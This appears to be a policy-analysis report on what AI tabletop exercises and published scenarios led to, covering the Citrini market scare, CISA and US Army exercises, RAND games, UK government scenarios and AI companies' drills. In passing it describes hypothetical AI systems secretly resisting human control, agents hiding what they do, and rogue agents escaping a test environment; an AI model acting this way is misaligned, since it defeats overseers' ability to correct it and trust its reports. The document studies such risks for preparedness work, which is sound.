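A story can change people's views even when they know it is invented. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 894 people wrote stories with an AI system that suggested how to continue. Some wrote about their own lives in an imagined future with a cyberattack on satellites, while others wrote about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. Because the participants helped to invent the stories, they almost certainly knew the events were not real. Afterwards, the cyberattack group was more supportive of satellite security than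 the comparison group by 0.67 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the cyberattack group was more supportive than about three-quarters of the comparison group.

Some of that change may have been learning, since many people have probably never thought about what they use satellites for. The effect was also unreliable. In a similar experiment with 1,007 people on cuts to science funding, the writers felt much closer to the risk, but their support for funding rose by only 0.10 standard deviations compared with people who wrote about something unrelated, a difference that could be due to chance. Attitudes hardly moved among people who already knew the subject fairly well, which is mildly reassuring for exercises with experts but not for briefings to busy ministers.

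In experiments published in 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock came closer to testing a disclaimer by labelling the same story as fact for some readers and fiction for others. The label generally made no difference to how much the story affected readers' beliefs. A "fiction" label differs slightly from the warning "a scenario, not a prediction", because a scenario's author usually wants readers to take the danger seriously.

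Testing whether a disclaimer changes how likely readers think an AI scenario is would not be difficult. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts, including a vivid near-future scenario and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. An organiser could instead give everyone the same scenario, with the disclaimer on a third of the copies, the authors' own probability for the main events on another third, and neither on the rest, then ask all the readers how likely those events are. A few hundred readers would be enough to detect a moderate effect.

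### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026 a scenario labelled as not a prediction seemed to move the stock market. On Sunday the 22nd, the small investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. In the story, AI displaces white-collar workers, who then spend less. Unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, falls by 38 per cent. OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces the preface, which includes the sentence "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction."

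On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 1.04 per cent and software shares by 3.82 per cent. *With his tariff plan in tatters* (Edwards, 2026) attributed the panic to "one real and one fictitious" source, the fictitious one being Citrini's essay. *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* (Vlastelica and Ford) reported that IBM lost 13 per cent, its worst day since 2000, and that DoorDash and American Express lost at least 6 per cent. Uber, Mastercard and Visa, which the essay also named, fell by 4 per cent or more. *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026) said that, despite its label, the story risked "mutating into fact" as it spread among investors.

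The timing of the market's fall fits the essay about 2028, but it also fits several other explanations. The Supreme Court had struck down President Trump's tariffs the previous Friday, and he spent the weekend announcing new ones. Towfighi's *Dow tumbles more than 800 points* put tariffs ahead of AI as a cause, while an analyst in CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* thought AI was the main reason. Software shares had also been falling on and off since 30 January, when, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026), Anthropic released plugins that competed with business software. On the Monday, Anthropic also published a post about modernising COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers, and that post explains IBM's fall better than the essay does.

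The best evidence for the essay's influence is that Visa, Mastercard and DoorDash fell at least four times as much as the index, which neither tariffs nor COBOL obviously explains. Citrini had described AI agents that avoid card fees and cheap copies that displace delivery apps. But journalists naturally mention the companies that fell, so a proper test would compare every company in the essay with similar companies that Citrini left out. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, told Bloomberg, as quoted by Oninvest, that the essay was a starting point for investors who were already worried. The essay probably contributed to the falls in the shares it named, but its part in the fall of the whole market is unclear.

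The falls also do not show that investors mistook the scenario for a forecast, because share prices can respond to small changes in probability. In the simplest calculation, an investor who had never considered a 38 per cent crash of this kind, and now gives it a 3 per cent chance, should value the index about 1.1 per cent lower (0.03 × 38), which is roughly how much the S&P 500 fell. DoorDash's fall requires a stronger belief, but investors still need not have thought the story would probably come true. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to the 1938 radio play of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened listeners even though the broadcasters occasionally told them it was a drama. Media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, so it is a weak precedent.

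Some critics treated the essay as a forecast. According to Fortune (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal based on current economic data. Others doubted that events could unfold as the essay describes, and the disclaimer does not answer that objection. Lichtenberg reports that Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times pointed out that if AI produces much more, consumption or investment must rise to match, and that the economist Tyler Cowen argued that prices would fall until most people could afford the goods.

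In a podcast interview five days after publication, van Geelen put the probability of the scenario at "maybe 10, 15 percent" (transcribed in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*, 2026). That is a forecast, and an alarming one for an economic collapse little more than two years away. Stating that probability in the preface would have been much more useful to investors than assuring them that the essay was not a prediction.

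### Arguments for and against the disclaimer

Organisers are often being honest when they say their results are not predictions. RAND's researchers did not know how a loss of control would come about, and any number they gave might have suggested knowledge they lacked. People whose job is to look for weaknesses do not always need a forecast. *From dictionaries to AI* (Fell, Gardó and colleagues, 2026) describes the European Central Bank's work on financial stability as identifying vulnerabilities, not forecasting crises. The British government also says its AI scenarios are not predictions.

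When organisers say that an exercise is not a prediction, officials can discuss the failure of a government supplier without anyone concluding that the government expects it. The players also do not have to agree first on how likely the failure is, a debate that might keep them from discussing who can order a shutdown.

Critics can reply that the disclaimer lets organisers persuade people without being accountable for what those people come to believe. The organisers can claim foresight if AI agents in hospitals go wrong in 2028, and cite the disclaimer if nothing happens. Meanwhile, a minister may have moved money because of a scenario that came with no estimate of its likelihood. *AI 2027* is more open to being proved wrong because it states that it aims at predictive accuracy, which gives critics something to check.

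Much of the disagreement depends on what the organisers recommend. Suppose the Calder report proposes a paper ordering system that would cost £2 million a year and prevent £100 million of harm if the agent failed. On those figures, the system is worth buying only if the chance of failure is at least 2 per cent a year. Organisers who recommend it are therefore claiming that failure is at least that likely, whether or not they call this a prediction. They can recommend a weekend phone number without a forecast, because it costs almost nothing and is worth having at nearly any probability of failure.

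### Attaching probabilities to the main steps

Organisers who ask for money could choose the three to five steps on which their conclusion depends and word each so that a stranger could check whether it had happened by a given date. Several people would then separately estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these estimates gives a probability for the whole story, which the organisers can compare with people's direct guesses of that probability. A large gap suggests that the story's detail persuaded the people who guessed.

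The prediction exchange Kalshi did something similar for the Citrini scenario, with a contract that pays out if at least three of five things happen before July 2028: unemployment above 10 per cent, a fall of more than 30 per cent in the S&P 500, a fall of more than 10 per cent in house prices in one of six cities, a labour share of national income below 50 per cent, and falling consumer prices. Traders at first put the chance at about 10 per cent, then at above 30 per cent in March. Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* lists the contract at 31 per cent.

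Those prices are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. The financial crisis of 2008–09 would have met three of the conditions (shares, house prices and consumer prices) without AI playing any part. Events that are easy to check often only approximate those in the scenario, and a contract that also required AI to be the cause would have led to long disputes about whether to pay out.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps has its own problems. If one sensible person gives each of the Calder story's five steps an 80 per cent chance and another gives each 60 per cent, their estimates for the whole story are about 33 and 8 per cent, a fourfold difference. The product also covers only one route to a drug shortage. A hospital could run short because of an ordinary software fault, so a shortage is more likely than the story, and a reader who confuses the two will underestimate the risk of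 a shortage. If the first step never happens, nobody can check the estimates for the later ones.

Numbers can also distort the exercise, because players who see a figure of 8 per cent may not take the morning seriously. The organisers should therefore collect the estimates beforehand and keep them sealed until play is over. They could publish a range, such as 5 to 20 per cent, to show how much the estimators disagreed. The minister may still refuse to publish any figure, because a newspaper could report that her department sees a one in five chance of a hospital AI disaster. The opposition would then ask why she had not already switched the agents off.

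## What government exercises led to

American officials have credited AI exercises with improving a playbook and starting a purchasing programme. British officials say that departments have tested policies against the government's AI scenarios. Nearly all of these claims come from the organisations that ran the exercises, but some can be checked against dates, budgets and later documents.

### CISA's exercises and its AI playbook

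CISA held its first AI exercise on 13 June 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, and from government agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. The scenario was a cybersecurity incident in a system that used AI, but CISA revealed little else about it. The participants worked through what their organisations would tell one another and how they would respond together.

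Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, hosted the second exercise later that year. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure used it to test a draft of the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA published in January 2025. The playbook covers how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what CISA may do with that information. When CISA announced the playbook, it said the two exercises had "helped refine" it, and the agency's director, Jen Easterly, said the roughly 150 specialists who took part had shaped it.

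This is a modest claim, and the dates don't support a stronger one. The day after the first exercise, CISA was already saying that the playbook would come out by the end of 2024, so the exercises did not give the agency the idea. It missed that deadline slightly, so they did not obviously speed up the work either. Because CISA had said from the start that the first exercise was supporting the playbook, it was almost certain to credit the exercises afterwards, and Easterly's thanks should hardly change an evaluator's estimate of how much they helped.

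The exercises could still have changed what the playbook contains. The second one tested a draft with people who would have to follow it, which is a good way to find faults. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts*, a blog post from a company that took part, credits the second exercise with making the playbook practical, but a specific example of a change would be better evidence than a partner's praise. CISA almost certainly has both the draft used in the exercise and the final text. Comparing them would take an afternoon and would largely show whether the exercise changed the playbook.

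Public statements show that the playbook's title and emphasis changed. In June 2024 CISA was planning an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" to help coordinate the response to incidents. By January 2025 the title no longer included "Incident", and the announcement put more weight on voluntary sharing. Omar Santos of Cisco still used the old title in a statement released with the finished playbook, so the change may have come late, perhaps after the second exercise. A lawyer or press officer, rather than the exercises, may have prompted it.

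The first exercise had a smaller but more believable benefit. Clayton Romans, a senior official in CISA's partnership with industry, told Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that it had helped the agency work out whom to contact at the companies after an AI incident, and vice versa. This is only level 1, reported learning, but it would have been useful to the Calder ministry. It is also plausible, because people who spend four hours in a room together learn whom to call. The benefit fades as they change jobs, so a list of contacts from 2024 may be of little use now.

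In *Thoughts*, a participant who blogs as josephtlucas said that CISA had run the exercise very well, but he doubted that it was working on the right problem. He found "information sharing" too broad a goal. A cloud provider, a security vendor and the Department of Justice hold different information and have different reasons to withhold it, and a company in the group may be taking part alongside its customers and competitors. He suspected that organisations already had ways to share information but that they thought the risks outweighed the benefits. He also wondered whether AI incidents differ enough from other cybersecurity incidents to need their own procedures.

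The playbook addresses part of this criticism, because a company that knows what CISA may do with a report has one less reason to withhold it. But a voluntary procedure doesn't give the company a reason to tell its competitors about a weakness. A tabletop exercise is a poor way to find out whether it would, because players lose nothing by sharing an invented secret.

There seems to be no public report of anyone using the playbook in a real incident. That is only weak evidence that nobody has, because companies often share such information in confidence. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would be a good case to examine, since the AI agents were working on a benchmark from OpenAI, which had taken part in the first exercise. An evaluator could ask whether and how soon either company told CISA what had happened, and whether anyone used the playbook at the time. So far, one can reasonably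 claim that the exercises improved a document (level 2) by an unknown amount, but no one has shown that they affected conduct in a real event (level 4).

### The US Army's exercise with technology executives

On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought executives from 14 companies to the Pentagon for a half-day event called AI Table Top Exercise 2.0. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, designed and moderated it. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026), the companies included Amazon Web Services, Booz Allen Hamilton, CrowdStrike, Darktrace, Google, Mattermost Federal, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Veria Labs and Wiz. The other two asked officials not to name them.

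The scenario was set in 2027, during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. An adversary was using AI to launch repeated cyberattacks on Army networks, and the attacks adapted faster than human defenders could respond. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* calls the event a wargame, but by the definitions used here it describes a tabletop exercise. Each executive suggested how to handle the attack, officers and officials then asked questions, and nobody played out the consequences.

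The sponsor's question made a purchase likely. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, said the aim was to identify existing AI tools that could give the Army's defenders an advantage, and the executives who answered ran companies that sell such tools. The organisers did also ask about weaknesses in the Army's old networks, and an executive could have replied that the Army should replace those first.

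Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, told reporters two days later that he had written down 19 things, "and none of them are a product." His main lesson was that the command had to decide how much risk to accept when it lets AI agents act alone. He had told his team to work out a "risk acceptance continuum", a scale of how much freedom agents should have in different circumstances. Pugh said, as an example, that the Army might accept less human control during a barrage of attacks in wartime than in peacetime. The evidence that Eubank learned something is fairly good, because he described the lesson while his memory was fresh and a format that invited sales pitches would not obviously produce it.

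Officials also promised to move quickly to buy some of the tools suggested in the discussion and test them with two cyber defence units, using rapid-procurement funds they had set aside beforehand. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) gives a target of 30 to 90 days for starting pilots. Setting money aside is a sensible way to ensure that an exercise has consequences. But before the executives arrived, the Army had already decided to spend the money, so the exercise can't be credited with that decision. The discussion could affect what the Army bought and perhaps from whom.

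### Whether Project Griffin came from the exercise

In August 2026 the Army asked companies to bid for Project Griffin, a pilot to build AI agents that take in data from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders. Pugh discussed the project's origins in a talk on 19 August. *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*, published by AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that the exercise "led to" a programme of rapid cyber-defence projects. Pugh's office had identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three areas of work, the first of which was Griffin.

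The words "led to" are the reporter's. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026), which also covers Pugh's talk, describes the exercise as part of the programme, known as ARDS. The exercise may have started the programme, but if ARDS already existed in April, the exercise helped to work out its details. A dated memo setting up ARDS would show whether it existed by then.

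At least one of the three areas is older than the exercise. Panoptic Junction, an AI tool that looks for threats on networks, dates from the Biden administration. In August, Pugh wanted it to act on the threats it found and to add agents that deceive attackers. Those ideas may well have come partly from the exercise, since participants in April had discussed how to lure and manipulate an enemy's AI agents.

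Griffin's specifications also resemble the lessons Eubank and Pugh drew from the exercise. The Army asked for a system that lets administrators adjust how confident an agent must be before it takes a given level of action, stop pending actions within seconds, and undo earlier ones. An adjustable threshold is a natural way to implement a scale of acceptable risk in software. But a careful engineer would probably have asked for all of this anyway, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in, which Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, called a "reality check".

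Events outside the exercise could also explain the whole programme. In the same month as the exercise, Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, two models with strong hacking abilities, and the US government was already hurrying to prepare for AI-driven attacks. With money set aside and a new threat in the news, the army would probably have bought some kind of AI defence that year even without the exercise. The exercise may have made Griffin the first choice, or brought it forward by a few months.

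The exercise did not bring the Griffin purchase forward as far as officials had hoped. The Army had allowed 90 days for starting pilots, but it issued the request for bids almost four months after the exercise and announced the winners after six months. However, Griffin may not be the purchase that officials promised in April. They may have tested other tools with the two units without announcing it.

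The winners were AWS and World Wide Technology, a technology services company. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) puts the combined value of the pilot at $2.6 million. AWS had attended the exercise. World Wide Technology is not among the 12 companies Axios named, but it could be one of the two that asked for anonymity.

It would be easy to read too much into AWS's success. The Army received more than 100 submissions, which it cut to ten and then to two. Suppose that all 14 companies at the exercise had applied and that the Army had drawn two winners at random from 100 applications. The chance that at least one of the 14 would win is

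1 − (86/100 × 85/99) ≈ 0.26.

An attendee would have won about a quarter of the time by luck alone, and AWS is a much stronger candidate than a random applicant. Harper reports no link between attendance and the award. The more realistic concern is that the companies that attended heard what the Army wanted months before anyone else and could influence how it described the problem. The Army could examine this by counting how many of the ten finalists had attended and comparing them with similar companies that had not.

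### Army Cyber Command's governance board

By October 2026 Army Cyber Command had a governance board that decided which tasks AI agents could do without supervision. The board made each decision after staff had watched an agent perform the task, which was a routine one (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). That October, a person was still involved in all of the agents' work.

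This sounds like the policy that Eubank, who runs the command, asked for in April, so a connection is plausible, but the resemblance is only partial. The idea from the exercise was that agents might get more freedom when the threat is greater, whereas the board gives an agent more freedom when the agent has done a task well. Any organisation that puts AI agents on its network needs some way to decide how much freedom to give them.

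Army Cyber Command was putting AI agents to work regardless of the exercise. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the command set up Task Force Lexington, a colonel-led team of about a dozen people who build and train agents, in April 2026. The exercise took place on 27 April, so it could have led to the task force only if the command created the unit within three days. The task force almost certainly came from earlier planning, and it would have needed rules for its agents whatever the executives said at the Pentagon. Ceder does not mention the exercise. An evaluator could start by finding out when the board first met, since a date before 27 April would rule out the exercise as the board's origin.

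About 15 chief executives took part in the Army's first AI exercise, in September 2025. The Army says the event "launched" Project ARIA, which aims to deliver AI models to units in the field, automate parts of the budget process, and manage supply chains. But leaders often use such gatherings to launch projects their staff have already prepared, so the exercise may not have caused ARIA. Pugh copied the format for cyber defence, which is decent evidence that the Army found it useful.

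### RAND's recommendations and what governments did

RAND's exercises since Robot Insurgency have produced many recommendations. Its summaries describe what players wanted governments to do, and people who repeat these recommendations can easily end up claiming that the exercises influenced governments.

The Viral Uplift players put biological surveillance first, according to *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). They also asked for monitoring of the spread of AI-enabled biological weapons and for more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Their advice depended on whether they thought AI merely helps people who could already make such weapons or changes the threat altogether, and on whether they thought it better to restrict the models or to pursue particular groups. Identifying these questions is useful to a government because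 the answers would change its policy.

A later budget for biological surveillance would be hard to trace to these exercises. Many people have wanted better surveillance since Covid-19, so officials who had never heard of Viral Uplift could still fund it. The request to monitor AI-enabled weapons is more distinctive. If a government set up an office to do that, and one of the 119 participants had drafted the proposal, RAND would have much stronger evidence that the exercises contributed.

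The European exercises gave RAND more direct contact with people who could act. RAND Europe ran them with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each of the three sessions had 15 to 20 senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands or France. Shamir and colleagues report that without an agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what kind of problem they had instead of responding to it. National agencies also lacked a basic assessment of how exposed their critical systems were, so the officials could not decide what to protect first. The officials also thought that governments could use public funding and contracts to get more information from AI developers.

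The officials could presumably take these good findings back to their ministries, but findings about what was missing in the game are not changes in German, Dutch or French policy. One of the recommendations also needs some caution because of who organised the exercises. The officials wanted independent technical capacity to evaluate AI models, which the AI Security Institute provides to the British government. The institute's staff know better than most people why a government might need this capacity, but they are also likely to write a scenario in which lacking it causes harm.

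Comparing neighbouring countries could help show whether the exercises had any effect. If Germany, the Netherlands and France all set thresholds for an AI crisis within a year or two, and similar European governments that held no exercise did not, the exercises would be a plausible cause. If every European Union member set thresholds at the same time, a new EU rule or a real attack would be a better explanation. The three governments may have agreed to take part because they were already worried, so a difference between countries would not prove that the exercises caused it.

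RAND has run far more games about the economy. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) covers 26 of them, played between April 2025 and May 2026 by people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. RAND concludes that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. The report came out on 16 November 2026, so it is too early to expect changes from it. But players in the first games could have taken ideas back to work more than a year and a half ago, and RAND could ask them whether they did.

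There is even less to assess for Cyber Surprise, another scenario in the series. Girven named it as the subject of a future after-action report, so it is worth revisiting if that report is published.

### The British government's AI scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and civil servants on scientific evidence, uses scenario planning. Its staff write the scenarios, and other departments are supposed to do the testing.

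The Government Office for Science created its first five AI scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)* gives their purpose as helping policymakers explore what different AI futures might imply. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains how the office chose them. Staff identified five important uncertainties: how capable AI would become, who would control and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how far countries would cooperate. They gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. They discarded those that seemed implausible or inconsistent, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

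The office published a new set on 15 June 2026, written with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It made job losses a separate, sixth uncertainty, because wide use of AI need not put many people out of work. The five new futures are:

- Slow Burn, in which progress slows and AI disrupts less than people expected
- Open Frontier, in which progress also slows, but freely available models help criminals and hostile states
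- Augmented Growth, in which AI does most remote work but people keep control of it and find new jobs
- Transformation Economy, in which similar AI replaces many workers and most of the profits go abroad
- Take-Off, in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything and the leading system secretly resists human control

All five scenarios leave out anything the British government might do in response. This makes them suitable for testing a policy, because the policy is not already part of the scenario.

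The Calder ministry could test its plan to hand drug ordering to AI agents against each future. In Augmented Growth, the agents mostly act as intended, and the plan works. In Open Frontier, hospitals face frequent attacks and sometimes agents that nobody controls. In Take-Off, the agents may appear to work perfectly while hiding what they are doing. The ministry might decide to keep a paper ordering system because it would help in at least two of the five futures.

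The office advises departments to look for actions like this, which help in more than one scenario. Somebody could mistake two futures out of five for a 40 per cent chance. The experts voted for the original futures because they were diverse and informative, not because they were equally likely. The office says that estimating likelihoods was outside the scope of the new set.

In the foreword, Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, writes that people across government have used the 2023 scenarios to "stress test policies". According to the summary, the scenarios are in regular demand. Stress testing would be level 2 or 3, depending on what the tests changed. But neither the foreword nor the summary names a department, a policy or a change that resulted from a test. The use could have ranged from showing the five futures on a slide to rewriting a strategy.

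The 2026 set is some evidence that people valued the first one, since the office put a good deal of work into the new set, and the AI Security Institute and a large department took part. Still, a team whose job is to write scenarios has its own reasons to produce new ones, and AI had changed so much since 2023 that the old set needed updating or withdrawing. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes how officials are meant to use the new scenarios, but not how they have used them.

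The office could make the claim much easier to assess by publishing one example, including the original policy, the weakness found when it was tested against a particular future scenario, and the revised policy. If these papers are too sensitive, it could at least state how many departments have run tests and how many changed something afterwards.

### Canada and the US Congress

The Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the scenario day that CIGI describes in spring 2025, so the findings could easily reach them. CIGI calls the findings preliminary and offers them as a starting point for more detailed work. If the office went on to do that work, it would be an effect worth recording, even though one exercise would only have led to another.

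On 21 July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also ran a cyber exercise with members of the House committees on homeland security and on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a bipartisan group played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China's. Members of Congress leave an unusually good public trail because they question officials on the record and put their names to bills. An evaluator could look for questions or bill clauses about the problems the players ran into, and check whether the same members had raised those problems before the exercise.

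These cases come mostly from the United States and its allies. Other governments may hold such exercises without disclosing the results. A Chinese ministry, for example, has little reason to tell foreigners about mistakes its officials made in an exercise.

### The cases compared

The table lists the levels that the public evidence makes at least plausible. The last column gives a grade for the claim that the exercise produced the effect.

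| Exercise | Date and players | Scenario | Claimed effect | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's two exercises | 2024; about 150 specialists from companies and governments | A cyber incident in a system that uses AI | Refined a playbook that CISA had already planned | 2 | Fair, but the size of the change is unknown |
| US Army, first AI exercise | September 2025; about 15 chief executives | Not described by the Army | Launched Project ARIA | 3 | Weak: the Army's word alone |
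| US Army, AI Table Top Exercise 2.0 | April 2026; executives from 14 companies, with Army and Cyber Command leaders | AI-driven attacks on Army networks in 2027 | Led to cyber-defence projects, including Griffin | 3 | Fair for the choice of projects, weak for the decision to spend |
| Viral Uplift | Reported April 2026; 119 participants in ten runs | Accidental release of an AI-generated virus | Players recommended better surveillance and early warning | 1 | Good for what players recommended; no government action traced |
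| RAND's economic games | April 2025 to May 2026; government, business and civil society | Economic disruption caused by AGI | Players warned of rapid job losses | 1 | Good for the warnings; too early for effects of the report |
| European exercises | Reported July 2026; 45 to 60 senior officials | Criminals misuse a state-backed AI model | Officials wanted crisis thresholds and independent testing | 1 | Good for what officials wanted; no government action traced |
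| UK AI scenarios | 2023 and June 2026; written with experts, no players | Five futures for 2030 | Departments tested policies against the 2023 set | 2 | Weak: the foreword and summary name no policy |

CISA and the Army reached the higher levels partly because each already had a use for the results. CISA had a draft playbook to correct, and the Army had money to spend. RAND's players had no such arrangement, so their recommendations depended on somebody picking them up later. A sponsor who wants an exercise to affect decisions should probably plan a use for the results too, but this makes the exercise's contribution harder to isolate, because the playbook or purchase was coming anyway. Keeping a dated copy of the draft or purchase list from the week before the exercise would solve much of that problem with almost no effort.

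## What company exercises and published AI scenarios led to

An AI company should find it easier than a government to act on an exercise, because it does not have to wait for a budget cycle or a parliament. If Calder's chief executive learned at ten in the morning that her engineers could not switch off the ordering agent, she could have them working on it by noon. But companies publish even less about their exercises than governments do, so outsiders have to rely on press reports, safety policies, and what executives say after something has gone wrong. Anyone can read published scenarios such as *AI 2027*, but the people who write them have to persuade somebody else to act.

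### Rehearsing the day after a catastrophe

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report of 9 October, is the most detailed public account of recent exercises inside AI companies. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They think the catastrophe would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts people off from their banks, the internet, or even power and water. It might start with a swarm of rogue agents escaping from a company's own test environment, or with somebody finding an unexpected use for a model already available.

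The executives are mainly rehearsing the political reaction to a disaster. They assume that Democrats would move fast to shut AI down but would struggle, because Congress understands the technology poorly, the economy depends heavily on building data centres, and no law can recall the models people have already downloaded. According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives believe that regulation cannot pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

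An exercise like this helps a company work out what Congress will do and how to influence it. It might show that the company has nobody who can explain an emergency shutdown to a senator. It is much less likely to show that the company should hold back a model, because play begins after the catastrophe. Similarly, if the Calder exercise had started with the parliamentary inquiry, nobody would have noticed that the ministry had no weekend phone number.

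Some of this is surely lobbying, and Shell, too, used its scenarios to persuade governments that oil companies had a lasting role. But a good briefing could also keep Congress from writing a bad law in a hurry. Curi mentions a bill that would require a "kill switch" on advanced AI. The bill has support from both parties and some of the industry, but experts doubt that anyone could switch off every AI system. A briefing that explained those doubts would improve the law and also suit the companies. To tell education from lobbying, an evaluator could compare what the companies tell Congress with what their engineers write internally.

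An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of possible scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's statement confirms that it holds something like tabletop exercises, but not that they are about Congress or that any of them changed a decision. The companies may well run technical drills too, but a political reporter is more likely to hear from the staff who deal with Washington than from the engineers who would have to contain a rogue agent.

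### What the companies promised about drills

The companies' safety policies are better evidence of their intentions, because each version is dated and outsiders can compare them. OpenAI has published three relevant documents.

| OpenAI document | Drills | Other provision for emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Safety drills, at a recommended minimum of one a year | A fast track for risks that develop quickly |
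| April 2025 | A lower priority than continuous red-teaming | The fast track remains |
| May 2026 | None mentioned | An incident response plan |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made the Safety Advisory Group, which brings together staff from across the company, responsible for calling for drills. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for foreseeable emergencies and to test whether OpenAI's response would hold up under the pressures of its own business and culture. Responding under those pressures is worth rehearsing, since a company may know how to stop a launch and still not do it. But the promise was weak because one drill a year was only a recommendation, and the company's leadership made the final decision on it, which the board could overrule.

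The document ends with two short scenarios that illustrate the rules. In one, the company's Preparedness team forecasts that a model's hacking ability will reach the highest risk level, "critical", within six months. The advisory group and the chief executive agree, the board does not object, and the company stops training the model until it has safeguards. In this scenario, the company has not promised the model to a customer, and no rival releases anything that week. A drill would have been most useful if it had added those pressures.

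OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes "Deprioritize safety drills" in its list of changes. OpenAI explained that it was turning to continuous red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses) and to assessing how well its safeguards work. A reasonable argument for the change is that a yearly drill covers one imagined emergency, whereas red-teamers can attack every new model and give engineers a list of faults to fix.

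However, red-teaming mostly tests safeguards, so it can miss problems that a drill could reveal in how people work together. A red-teamer attacking Calder's agent might discover that it can get administrators' passwords, but not that two managers each think the other can order a shutdown. OpenAI's staffing rules also make practice more valuable, because some of the people who handle the next emergency may never have handled one together. Members of the Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, although the leadership can reappoint them, and the company expects the chair to rotate.

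OpenAI's newest document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI says it has a plan for detecting, investigating and containing AI safety incidents and for reporting them to the authorities on time. This is a playbook in the sense used here, but OpenAI does not promise to practise it. The California act requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but not to hold drills. The European code does not seem to require drills either; if it did, OpenAI would have had a good reason to mention them in this document.

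Anthropic made a firmer commitment in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to run exercises to check that it was ready for incidents such as a pause in training or a security breach involving a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic has rewritten the policy since then. Even a firm commitment shows only that a company planned to hold exercises. An evaluator would still need to know whether the company held them and what it changed afterwards.

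It is unclear who would run OpenAI's drills today. In 2023 the company gave that job to its Preparedness team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. OpenAI had already made drills a lower priority fifteen months before the reported reorganisation, so the reorganisation cannot explain that decision.

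### Pauses after real incidents

Companies made large safety decisions in 2026, but publicly gave reasons other than exercises or scenarios. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed development because of safety concerns, then resumed once they had new safeguards.

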